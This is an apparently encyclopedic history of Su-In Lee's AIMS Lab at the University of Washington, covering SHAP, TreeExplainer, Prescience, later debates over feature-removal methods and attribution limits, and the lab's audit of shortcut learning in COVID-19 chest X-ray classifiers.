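# Su-In Lee's AIMS Lab and the Explainability Researchers It Trained

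## The lab and the making of SHAP, 2010 to 2020

The AI for bioMedical Sciences (AIMS) Lab is a research group at the University of Washington in Seattle. Its head, the computer scientist Su-In Lee, works on machine learning for biology and medicine, particularly explainable AI, which tries to explain why a model gave a particular output. The lab is best known for SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that Lee and her doctoral student Scott Lundberg published in 2017. SHAP gives each input a number for how much it contributed to a single prediction. Lee's students later extended the method, questioned it and applied it to medical AI systems, and several of them have since moved to AI companies, hospitals and biotechnology firms.

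According to the Lee Lab, Lee earned her doctorate at Stanford under Daphne Koller in 2009, held a visiting post in computational biology at Carnegie Mellon, and joined the University of Washington in 2010. The AIMS Lab works in three areas: AI methods, the molecular biology of diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, and clinical medicine, where members build models and audit existing ones.

The table lists the students whose work matters most here. Most of the dates come from Lee's slides, *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine*. The descriptions of some contributions come from two doctoral theses, Ian Covert's *Transparent Machine Learning* (2023) and Joseph Janizek's *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models* (2022). "By" marks the earliest year a student appears in the lab's papers or teaching, and "to" marks the year of the doctorate.

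| Student | Years in the lab | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Lundberg | by 2016, to 2019 | SHAP, Prescience and TreeExplainer |
| Gabriel Erion | by 2018, to 2021 | TreeExplainer; CoAI, which lowers the cost of gathering the inputs to a clinical prediction |
| Nicasia Beebe-Wang | to 2022 | Models linking gene expression to Alzheimer's disease |
| Joseph Janizek | to 2022 | Explanations as a constraint during training; explained predictions of cancer-drug combinations |
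| Ian Covert | to 2023 | A common framework for explanation methods; faster Shapley estimates |
| Hugh Chen | by 2019 | TreeExplainer |
| Alex DeGrave | by 2019 | TreeExplainer; audits of medical image classifiers |
| Chris Lin | by 2022 | ContrastiveVI, with Weinberger |
| Ethan Weinberger | by 2023 | ContrastiveVI, which isolates what a treatment changes in single-cell data |

A computational biology group has an unusual reason to care about explanations, because the prediction itself may be of little use. One of the lab's projects predicts the number of Alzheimer's plaques in a brain from the activity of its genes, but the brains come from people who have died, and a pathologist has already counted the plaques. A biologist wants to know which genes drove the model's prediction. Patients and doctors have a related need. In *Course introduction*, Covert and Lee (2022) gave the example of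 an oncologist and a patient who receive a forecast of how a cancer will respond to a drug and both ask why.

The traditional way to get an answer was to fit a linear model and read off its weights, usually with some loss of accuracy. Even a model considered readable could fail to give a clear answer. *Explainable Machine Learning for Science and Medicine*, Lundberg's 2019 dissertation, describes an early project, ChromNet, that used 1,451 experimental datasets to infer which proteins act together on human DNA. Its model was a network of statistical dependencies, which people normally regard as readable, but with so many variables, near-duplicate experiments hid the real links, and Lundberg had to devise a way to group them.

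### The red light

SHAP grew out of a project to give advance warning of hypoxaemia, a drop in blood oxygen, during surgery. Lee proposed the project with Jerry Kim, an anaesthesiologist at Seattle Children's Hospital. The anaesthesiologists they met wanted more than a forecast. "We want to know why," they said, as Lee recalled in a University of Washington release (2018).

Lundberg later told the story on the programming show Podcast.__init__. He said that when a red light comes on in the operating theatre, the doctor knows that something bad may happen, but not what, and has to check everything. Lundberg first tried linear models. He also drew on unfinished work by a friend, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, whose method LIME fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complex one around a single prediction. He then connected these to earlier proposals for explaining models with Shapley values, which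 in his experience few people had taken up. He wrote the first version in the programming language Julia, for speed, and released it as open-source software only because other graduate students told him they wanted to use it.

A Shapley value is a rule from game theory, published by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for splitting a total among players who produced it together. Let the players join one at a time, note how much the total rises as each joins, and average each player's rise over every possible order of joining. In a feature attribution, which scores each input of a model by its contribution to one prediction, the players are the inputs (features) and the total is the change in the model's output. If *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the output when only the features in *S* are known, feature *i* receives

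$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what *i* adds to the features already in *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

A patient's predicted risk might be 10% when neither of two features, A and B, is known, 20% with A alone, 14% with B alone and 40% with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes after B, for an average of 18. B adds 4 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after A, for an average of 12. The two averages sum to 30 points, the full rise from 10% to 40%. But A alone adds only 10 points and B alone only 4. The other 16 appear only when both are known, and averaging splits them evenly, 8 to each. Someone who sees only the two averages cannot tell that the features interacted.

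### The 2017 paper

Other researchers had applied Shapley values to predictive models before. What Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, added was a proof that much of the rest of the field was, without knowing it, working on the same problem. They began by treating an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple one that stands in for the complex one near a single input. Many existing explanations, they noticed, had the same additive form:

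$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here each *z'ᵢ* is 1 if feature *i* is present and 0 if it is withheld, φ₀ is the output with every feature withheld, and the φᵢ are the attributions. In the example above, φ₀ is 10, so with both features present the explanation gives 10 + 18 + 12 = 40, which matches the model's output. With only A present, the explanation gives 10 + 18 = 28, but the model gives 20. Lundberg has since called such gaps explanation error, and suggests that anyone who uses the scores for a high-stakes decision should measure it.

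Six published methods fit the form. Three already computed Shapley values. Shapley regression values require retraining the model on every subset of features, while Shapley sampling values avoid retraining by averaging over values from the training data. Quantitative Input Influence, developed independently, uses nearly the same sampling scheme. The other three were LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. DeepLIFT passes credit backwards through a neural network by comparing each input with a reference value, and layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference values set to zero.

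Lundberg and Lee then set out three properties an additive explanation should have. *Local accuracy* requires the attributions, plus φ₀, to sum to the model's actual output for the given input. *Missingness* requires a feature that is absent from the input to receive zero. *Consistency* requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution must not fall. They adapted a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young to prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation therefore had to violate local accuracy or consistency in some cases.

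*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates the theorem and points out that the attribution is unique only once someone has chosen what the model outputs for each subset of features, a choice the theorem leaves open. Lundberg and Lee defined this output as the average prediction given the known features, but usually computed it as if the features were independent. The lab's own students later argued over this substitution.

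There was also the matter of cost. The formula sums over every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Kernel SHAP, the paper's general-purpose method, replaces the sum with a regression. It runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that with one particular weighting the coefficients are the Shapley values. For a subset of size |*z'*| out of *M* features, the weight is

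$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

The weighting strongly favours very small and very large subsets. With 15 features, a subset of one counts 1,716 times as much as a subset of seven. Kernel SHAP needed fewer evaluations of the model than earlier sampling methods to reach a given accuracy. Its result was still an estimate, which varied from run to run unless the sample was large. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain small images of handwritten digits.

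They also checked the scores against human judgement. In one test, participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk read about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved on a quiz. The men got 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earned $5, and participants divided the credit. The Shapley split is $3, $2 and nothing. The participants' most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with its rivals, and a second test with a two-symptom "sickness score" gave the same result. These toy games, with 52 and 30 participants, are decent evidence that the Shapley rule matches ordinary ideas of fair credit, but almost no evidence that doctors will make better use of SHAP scores.

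### Prescience

The surgery project did put explanations in front of doctors. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues described the system, Prescience, in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the work in October 2018. The team trained gradient boosting machines, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on records of 53,126 procedures at two Seattle hospitals over two years. They defined hypoxaemia as a fall in blood oxygen saturation to 92% or lower. The models estimated before surgery whether a patient would become hypoxaemic at any point, and during surgery whether it would happen in the next five minutes.

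The display showed a patient's risk and how much each factor contributed to it. In one example, the odds of hypoxaemia were 2.4 times normal. A high body mass index multiplied the odds by 1.9, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4 and all remaining factors by 1.2, while a normal pulse multiplied them by 0.75. This follows from the additive form, since contributions that add up on a logarithmic scale multiply when converted to odds. During an operation, a doctor can change the volume of air per breath but not the patient's body mass index.

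For the test, five practising anaesthesiologists viewed replayed records on a web page and estimated the risk of hypoxaemia, giving 198 estimates before surgery and 523 during it. Each had help from Prescience on about half of the cases. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a case that led to hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.50.

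| Task | Anaesthesiologists alone | With Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The doctors clearly did better with the system, but it always showed them the risk estimate and the explanation together. An anaesthesiologist who ignored the explanation and copied the estimate would have scored about 0.83 before surgery, well above what the assisted doctors managed. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledged that when doctors departed from the system's estimate, they were more often wrong than right. The trial is therefore good evidence for the predictions, but it did not test the value of the explanations.

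The study's headline figure of 2.4 million more anticipated episodes a year in the United States is extrapolated to 30 million operations. It assumes that doctors now anticipate 15% of episodes and would anticipate 30% with Prescience's help. On the same assumption, Covert and Lee's course slides give a figure of 43% for Prescience alone.

The team also reported that a fifth of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the anaesthesiologist's control, and inferred that many episodes might be preventable. Attributions alone can't support that inference, for a reason Lundberg himself has explained. Doctors give a protective drug to patients they are worried about, so a model trained on their records associates the drug with the doctors' concern. Because that concern is a stronger signal than the drug's benefit, the drug raises the predicted risk. By his account, withholding treatment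 would make a patient look healthier to such a model. The Prescience data contained a likely example. High levels of inspired oxygen were associated with higher risk, and the team suspected this was because those patients were already more ill.

### Exact values for trees

Prescience used decision trees, as did much of applied machine learning outside images and text, and for trees the computation required for sampling could be avoided. Lundberg, Erion and Lee addressed this problem in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018). *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues including Chen and DeGrave, gave the full account of the method, called TreeExplainer. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2020.

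Before it, the only quick way to score features for a single tree prediction, apart from printing the decision path, was an unpublished heuristic by a programmer named Saabas. It follows the path from the root of the tree to the leaf and credits the feature at each split with the change in expected output. For example, a tree might output 80 if a patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise. If half of all patients have each symptom, independently, the average output is 20. Knowing that a patient has a fever raises the expected output to 40, and knowing that they also have a cough raises it to 80. A tree that splits on fever first therefore gives fever 20 points and cough 40, even though the two symptoms play identical roles. The scores differ because the heuristic uses only the order in which the tree splits, and averaging over both orders gives each symptom 30.

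TreeExplainer does that averaging without listing the orderings. Where a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the matching branch. Where it splits on a withheld feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every subset would take exponential time. The algorithm can avoid the repetition because only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it, and the Shapley formula weights a subset only by its size. It therefore goes down the tree once, keeping a running tally of how much of the total weight for each subset size goes to each branch. At each leaf, it takes each feature out of the tally in turn to find what that feature added. An ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and Shapley values add up in the same way, so a feature's score for the whole model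 is the sum of its scores for the trees.

*Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, a paper on automated vehicles that uses the method, reports that it reduces the computation from O(*TL*2ᴺ) to O(*TLD*²), for *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and depth *D*, and *N* features. For one of the lab's medical models, which had 6,765 trees of depth 4 and 79 features, the expression falls from about 6.5 × 10²⁸ to under two million. The values are also exact, with no sampling noise, for this particular way of withholding features.

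The method's speed let the team explain the model's prediction for every patient in a dataset and look for patterns among the explanations. Lundberg and colleagues estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to compute the basic scores on their kidney data, and more than three years to compute the interaction scores. They used three datasets: a US health survey of 14,407 people with twenty years of follow-up on deaths, 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease, and 147,000 hospital procedures whose duration the model predicted.

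In the survey data, some measurements had little importance on average but a great deal for a few people. The Allen School, the university's computer science school, gives high blood protein as an example. These rare effects nearly all raised the risk of death, because many out-of-range results are linked to early death and few to an unusually long life. A systolic blood pressure of 180 added more to the predicted risk of a younger person than of an older one.

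The team introduced SHAP interaction values, which divide credit among pairs of features, to separate such combinations from the effects of single features. In the two-feature example above, the values would be 10 points for A, 4 for B and 16 for the pair. For age and sex, they showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women peaked at about age 60. In the kidney data, a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when urea in the blood was also high, which fits the idea that inflammation speeds kidney decline. The model cannot establish that idea, for the same reason that Prescience could not identify which episodes were preventable.

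The hospital data gave the most convincing result because the question there was about the model, not disease. Lundberg and colleagues trained the model on the first year of records, simulated three years of use, and divided its error, rather than its prediction, among the features. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall error did not visibly change, but the plot for room 6 showed when the swap happened. The same plots revealed an unnoticed temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records. They also showed that one heart diagnosis slowly became less useful to the model as the technology and staffing for its treatment changed.

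### How widely people use it

Lundberg wrote in 2019 that hundreds of data scientists used the lab's software every day. The 2017 paper had more than 50,000 citations by the time of Lee's slides, which include work from 2025. The tree algorithm is built into XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard packages for building tree models, so their users can compute SHAP values without installing SHAP.

Most people who use SHAP are probably not doctors responding to a warning. Lundberg, by then at Microsoft Research, said on Podcast.__init__ that the easiest use of these tools is debugging, by data scientists who want to understand the model they built. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found that SHAP had become the dominant way to explain predictions in anaesthesiology, the field where the method began, but that hospitals had largely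 not adopted the models it explains.

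## Students' work on what feature attributions mean, 2019 to 2023

A Shapley value depends on comparing a model's output with and without a feature. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so something has to replace the withheld value. Lundberg and Lee's theorem does not specify the replacement, and different replacements can lead to very different explanations of the same prediction. Between 2019 and 2023, Lee's students worked on how to choose one. Researchers elsewhere argued that no replacement would make the scores mean what many users think they mean.

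### Black pixels

The simplest stand-in is a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of information. In 2020 Pascal Sturmfels, working with Lundberg and Lee, compared baselines for image classifiers using a method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. At the image itself it can be close to zero even for important pixels, because the network is already sure of its answer. Integrated gradients therefore starts from the baseline image, fades gradually into the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. For pixel *i* of image *x*, with baseline *x′*, the score is

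$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline.

A common baseline is an all-black image. With this baseline, *xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ* is zero for a black pixel, so its score is zero however much the network relies on it. In a picture of a killer whale, the black parts of the animal all score zero. Similarly, in medical data, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but with a baseline of zero it would add nothing to the explanation of a patient's risk.

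The alternative baselines also had faults. The image furthest from the original in colour contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly. A blurred copy gives more weight to fine detail, because blurring barely changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours. Random noise will match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many baselines reduces the effect of these matches, but someone still has to choose where the baselines come from. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee did not name a best baseline, and they warned against judging attributions by eye. In one set of handwritten digits, a patch in the corner encoded the answer and the network learned to use it, but a simple edge detector produced the more convincing picture of what mattered.

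### Using explanations in training

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, used the whole training set as the baseline. Their method, expected gradients, averages the integrated gradients score over training examples:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

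Here *D* is the training data and α is a random position between the baseline and the input. Because the formula is a single average, random draws can estimate it. During training, one draw per example is enough, since the errors average out over many steps. Integrated gradients, by contrast, usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations per explanation.

This made explanations fast enough to compute during training. An attribution prior adds a penalty to the usual training error when a model's explanations look wrong. In 2017 Andrew Ross and colleagues had penalised a model for relying on features that a person had marked as irrelevant, but people often don't know in advance which features those are. Erion and colleagues instead penalised implausible patterns in the attributions, such as very different scores for neighbouring pixels or for genes that work together.

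They tested the gene version on leukaemia. The model used a patient's gene activity to predict the drug concentration that would kill half of the patient's tumour cells. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. Over ten training runs, the network with the penalty made significantly better predictions than the one without it (*p* = 0.002). The improvement disappeared when the team scrambled the map of which genes interact, and extra training without the penalty did not produce it either. These two controls are good evidence that the biological knowledge helped. But the *p*-value compares training runs, so it does not show how much the result depended on which patients were in the test set.

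The most important genes in the penalised model were also linked to 155 known biological pathways, compared with two for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because the penalty is designed to spread importance among related genes.

On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the penalty cut accuracy from 93% to 85%, but on very noisy images the penalised model was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one.

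### Two features with the same information

When stand-in values come from a whole dataset, researchers must also decide whether those values should be consistent with the features that remain. Interventional removal fills in a withheld feature independently of the others, while conditional removal fills it in based on their values. Suppose a model outputs *x*₁ and ignores *x*₂, but *x*₂ is always an exact copy of *x*₁. Both average 0, and both are 10 in the case being explained. If *x*₁ is withheld, interventional removal fills in values that average 0, while conditional removal fills in 10 because *x*₂ is 10.

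| | Interventional removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature known | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only *x*₁ known | 10 | 10 |
| Output with only *x*₂ known | 0 | 10 |
| Output with both known | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of *x*₁ | 10 | 5 |
| Shapley value of *x*₂ | 0 | 5 |

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, called the decision a catch-22. Interventional removal tests the model on impossible inputs. For example, if one column of the data is always the product of two others, filling it in independently creates rows that could never occur and that the model has learned nothing about. Dylan Slack and colleagues had shown how to exploit this by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP's explanations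 did not reveal the discrimination.

Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but its scores depend on which features the user chooses to list. Kumar and colleagues proved this by adding a redundant copy of a feature. In the earlier example, where a patient's predicted risk rose by 30 points, feature A received 18 points and feature B 12. If the data also include C, an exact copy of B, conditional removal gives A 20.7 points and B and C 4.7 each. The prediction is the same, but A looks more important and the information in B looks less important. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different results for a sensitive feature.

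Kumar and colleagues raised another objection, which applies even when features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two features that each average zero, and their values are 1 and 100. Each feature gets half the credit for the output of 100. This is defensible as a division of credit, because the output averages zero unless both values are known, but it doesn't help someone decide which feature to change. Raising the first feature by 1 would double the output, while raising the second by 1 would increase it by only 1%.

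Lee's group replied within months with *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), which argued that the two kinds of removal answer different questions and that the right one depends on the application. An explanation for a rejected loan applicant should be true to the model, because the applicant wants to know what the bank's model does. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any particular model and needs an explanation that is true to the data.

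They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a model to predict default and then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to their average values, one at a time. Predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by interventional score. This was almost guaranteed because the model was linear, and in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

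In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues took real gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they were also nonzero for genes the lasso had dropped. But interventional scores did about as well when the team switched to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculation for the conditional scores took six hours.

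This reply helps a user choose a method for a clearly stated question, but it does not remove the defects that Kumar and colleagues identified. Chen and colleagues encountered one of them in a model of mortality that did not use body mass index. Conditional removal still gave the index credit, and including it in the list of features lowered the other features' scores. Chen and colleagues thought this effect might help detect models that rely on a sensitive feature through its proxies.

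Researchers have adopted the distinction but have not settled the dispute. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests interventional values for models that use few features and conditional values where inputs are highly correlated. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) runs its fairness test with both kinds of values on four prediction tasks from US census data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Dominik Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional removal for almost all uses, while Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer conditional removal for risk management because interventional removal can produce implausibly large scores for correlated features.

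*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no method can guarantee a ranking of correlated features that is both faithful to each model and the same across equally good models. If two features carry nearly the same information, one good model may rely mostly on the first and an equally good model mostly on the second. A faithful ranking will then change from one model to the other, while a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one of the models or leave the two features unranked. Removing features in a different way doesn't avoid this problem.

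### A common description of 26 methods

Other methods besides SHAP also fill in missing features. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods all work by withholding features and measuring what changes. Three choices define each of these removal-based methods: how to remove a feature, which output to explain, and how to summarise the effects of removing many different sets of features. The table gives five examples. SAGE is a method for whole datasets that the same three researchers had introduced earlier in 2020.

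| Method | How it removes features | What it explains | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Conditional or interventional | One prediction | Shapley values |
| LIME, for images | Default values | One prediction | Fits an additive model |
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
| Permutation test | Interventional | Error over a dataset | Removes one feature at a time |
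| SAGE | Conditional | Error over a dataset | Shapley values |

The choices are independent, so a user can combine them freely. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods this way. The framework also makes it easier to find out why methods disagree. If SHAP and occlusion rank an image's pixels differently, the cause may be how they remove features, how they summarize the results, or both, and changing one at a time will show which.

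Covert and colleagues argued that only conditional removal is consistent with the rules of probability, and that it lets every method in the family measure how much information a feature carries. Five months earlier, Lundberg and Lee, writing with Chen and Janizek, had recommended being true to the model for most applications. The two positions are compatible, since the information a feature carries is different from the model's use of it, but a user looking for the lab's advice could find support for either.

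### FastSHAP

Conditional removal is hard to compute, and Shapley values are slow to compute for large models even without it. Kernel SHAP, for example, solves a new regression for every prediction. In *FastSHAP*, a collaboration between Lee's lab and New York University, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to produce all the scores for a prediction in one pass.

The obvious way to train such a network would be to show it many correct Shapley values, which would be far too expensive to compute. FastSHAP avoids this by using the regression behind Kernel SHAP as the training objective. Each training step picks an input and a random subset *S* of its features, with the same weighting as Kernel SHAP. The original model supplies its output *v(S)* for that subset, and the network proposes a score φᵢ for every feature. The error is

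$$\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2$$

The scores of the known features should add up to the change in output those features cause. As with Kernel SHAP, the Shapley values are the best-fitting scores that sum to the full change in output, so a flexible enough network with enough data will learn to produce them.

Jethani and colleagues obtained *v(S)* by training another network to imitate the original model when part of the input is hidden. A perfect imitation would give the output that conditional removal requires.

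FastSHAP explained 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.04 minutes, while Kernel SHAP took 454 minutes. FastSHAP first needed 694 minutes of training, so it starts to save time after about 1,500 images. On tabular data, where the team could calculate reliable Shapley values for comparison, Kernel SHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 model runs per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy on three of the datasets.

The researchers could not calculate the true Shapley values for images, so they hid the highest-scoring pixels and measured how quickly the classifier's accuracy fell. FastSHAP did best on this test. When they revealed the top pixels instead, a version of Kernel SHAP with conditional removal did better than FastSHAP. These tests show that FastSHAP finds pixels that matter to the classifier, but they do not show that its scores are close to the true Shapley values.

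### Stability

If a tiny change to an image leaves the prediction alone but rearranges the explanation, it is hard to trust the explanation. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how far the scores can move. For Shapley values with conditional removal, they proved that

$$\|\phi(f,x) - \phi(f,x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,(L + 2BM)\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

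The left side is the change in the scores when the input changes from *x* to *x′*. On the right, *d* is the number of features, *L* is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change, and *B* is the largest size of that output. *M* measures how quickly the likely values of the missing features change as the known ones change. With interventional removal or a fixed baseline, the 2*BM* term disappears, so the guarantee is stronger. *M* can be very large when one feature is nearly a combination of others, which is also when the choice of removal method matters most.

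For changes to the model, conditional removal has the advantage instead. If two models agree on every realistic input, conditional removal gives them the same scores, but interventional removal may not, because it also uses unrealistic inputs, on which the models can differ. This counters the trick that Slack and colleagues devised, assuming the conditional values are exact, but in practice they are difficult to estimate. Lin and colleagues refer readers on that point to a review of Shapley algorithms by Chen, Covert, Lundberg and Lee, published in its final form in 2023.

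The bounds describe the worst case, and in many of the experiments the scores moved much less than the bounds allow. Training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made them even more stable. But stability alone is not enough, since a method that gave every feature a score of zero would be perfectly stable, as Lin and colleagues note.

### What a score cannot reveal

Some critics object to the Shapley value itself. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that fixes the prediction. Suppose a rule outputs 1 when at least one of two switches is on, and only the first is on. The first switch alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. If each switch is on half the time, the Shapley values are 3/8 for the first and −1/8 for the second. The second gets a nonzero score because,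 when the state of the first is unknown, learning that the second is off makes an output of 1 less likely.

In this example, the two definitions of importance simply differ. More troublingly, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions with yes-or-no inputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens because the Shapley formula counts sets of features that an explanation should exclude. SHAP's ranking is therefore not a reliable way to find out which facts were enough to produce a decision.

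In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that a feature can have a positive score even when increasing it would not increase the output, and a score of zero even when it matters. People often assume otherwise. The theorem covers SHAP, integrated gradients and every other method with two properties. The scores must sum to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline, and if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score must depend only on its own function.

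A model with one feature shows why. The feature's SHAP score is the model's output for a given case minus its average output. If these are 0.6 and 0.4, the score is 0.2, whether the output is rising or falling at that point. Changing the model far from that case can move the average, and so the score, to any value without changing the model's behaviour nearby. So for models as flexible as neural networks, a user who relies only on the score is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss at telling whether the output is rising or falling.

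To test whether their worst-case theorem mattered in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing at finding which direction to change a feature or whether the model responded to it at all. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tried was close to guessing.

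These results are consistent with the loan experiment by Chen and colleagues, because the theorem does not apply to linear models. Very different models can still get the same score despite the stability bounds of Lin and colleagues, which show only that similar models get similar scores. Bilodeau and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that the user must first decide what question to ask, but they propose answering it by testing the model directly. For example, to find out whether a classifier responds to a watermark on an X-ray, one can change the watermark many times and record the output.

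## From medical image audits to internal representations, 2020 to 2026

Two of Lee's students had already run a very similar test. Early in the pandemic, many research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, which would have helped hospitals short of laboratory tests. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that the networks relied largely on shortcuts, patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

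### X-rays from two sources

The shortcuts came from how researchers had assembled their data. Many teams took their positive X-rays from one source and their negative X-rays from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a typical dataset, with 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. The positive X-rays came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 images mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers.

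They also built a second dataset that looked safer because its positive and negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region of Spain. But the 96,270 negatives came from one hospital, while the 1,596 positives came from several hospitals and were taken over a different period. They tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other dataset.

| Training data | AUC on the same sources | AUC on outside hospitals |
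|---|---|---|
| US hospital and GitHub-COVID | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Guessing scores 0.50, so at outside hospitals the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost more. In his doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) reports that nine other network designs, including some built specifically for COVID-19, also did much worse on outside images.

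The drop alone does not prove that the networks used shortcuts, because the two datasets might have posed different tasks. Images in scientific papers probably show more obvious disease than images of patients who merely tested positive. To check, the team counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

### Finding the shortcuts

The team first used expected gradients, the lab's attribution method, to see what the networks relied on, with COVID-negative training images as the baseline. The resulting maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on published figures, and the edges of the image, where differences in posture show up.

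Such a map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of, so the team trained a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators, to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. Training penalised the generators if another network could tell their images from real ones, or if converting an image and then converting it back failed to restore the original. The generators learned to make the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also to add or remove side markers and change the brightness of the borders.

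The generators learned from the data rather than from the classifiers, so the altered images alone showed only which shortcuts were available. When the team ran those images through the classifiers, the diagnoses reliably flipped, which suggests that the classifiers depended mostly on the features the generators had changed.

The most direct evidence came from editing X-rays by hand. When the team swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative one rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the estimate more. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in positive X-rays, also raised it. According to DeGrave, both effects held across a random sample of X-rays.

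The team cropped every image to remove the markers, a known shortcut, and retrained the networks. Accuracy at outside hospitals did not improve, probably because many other shortcuts remained.

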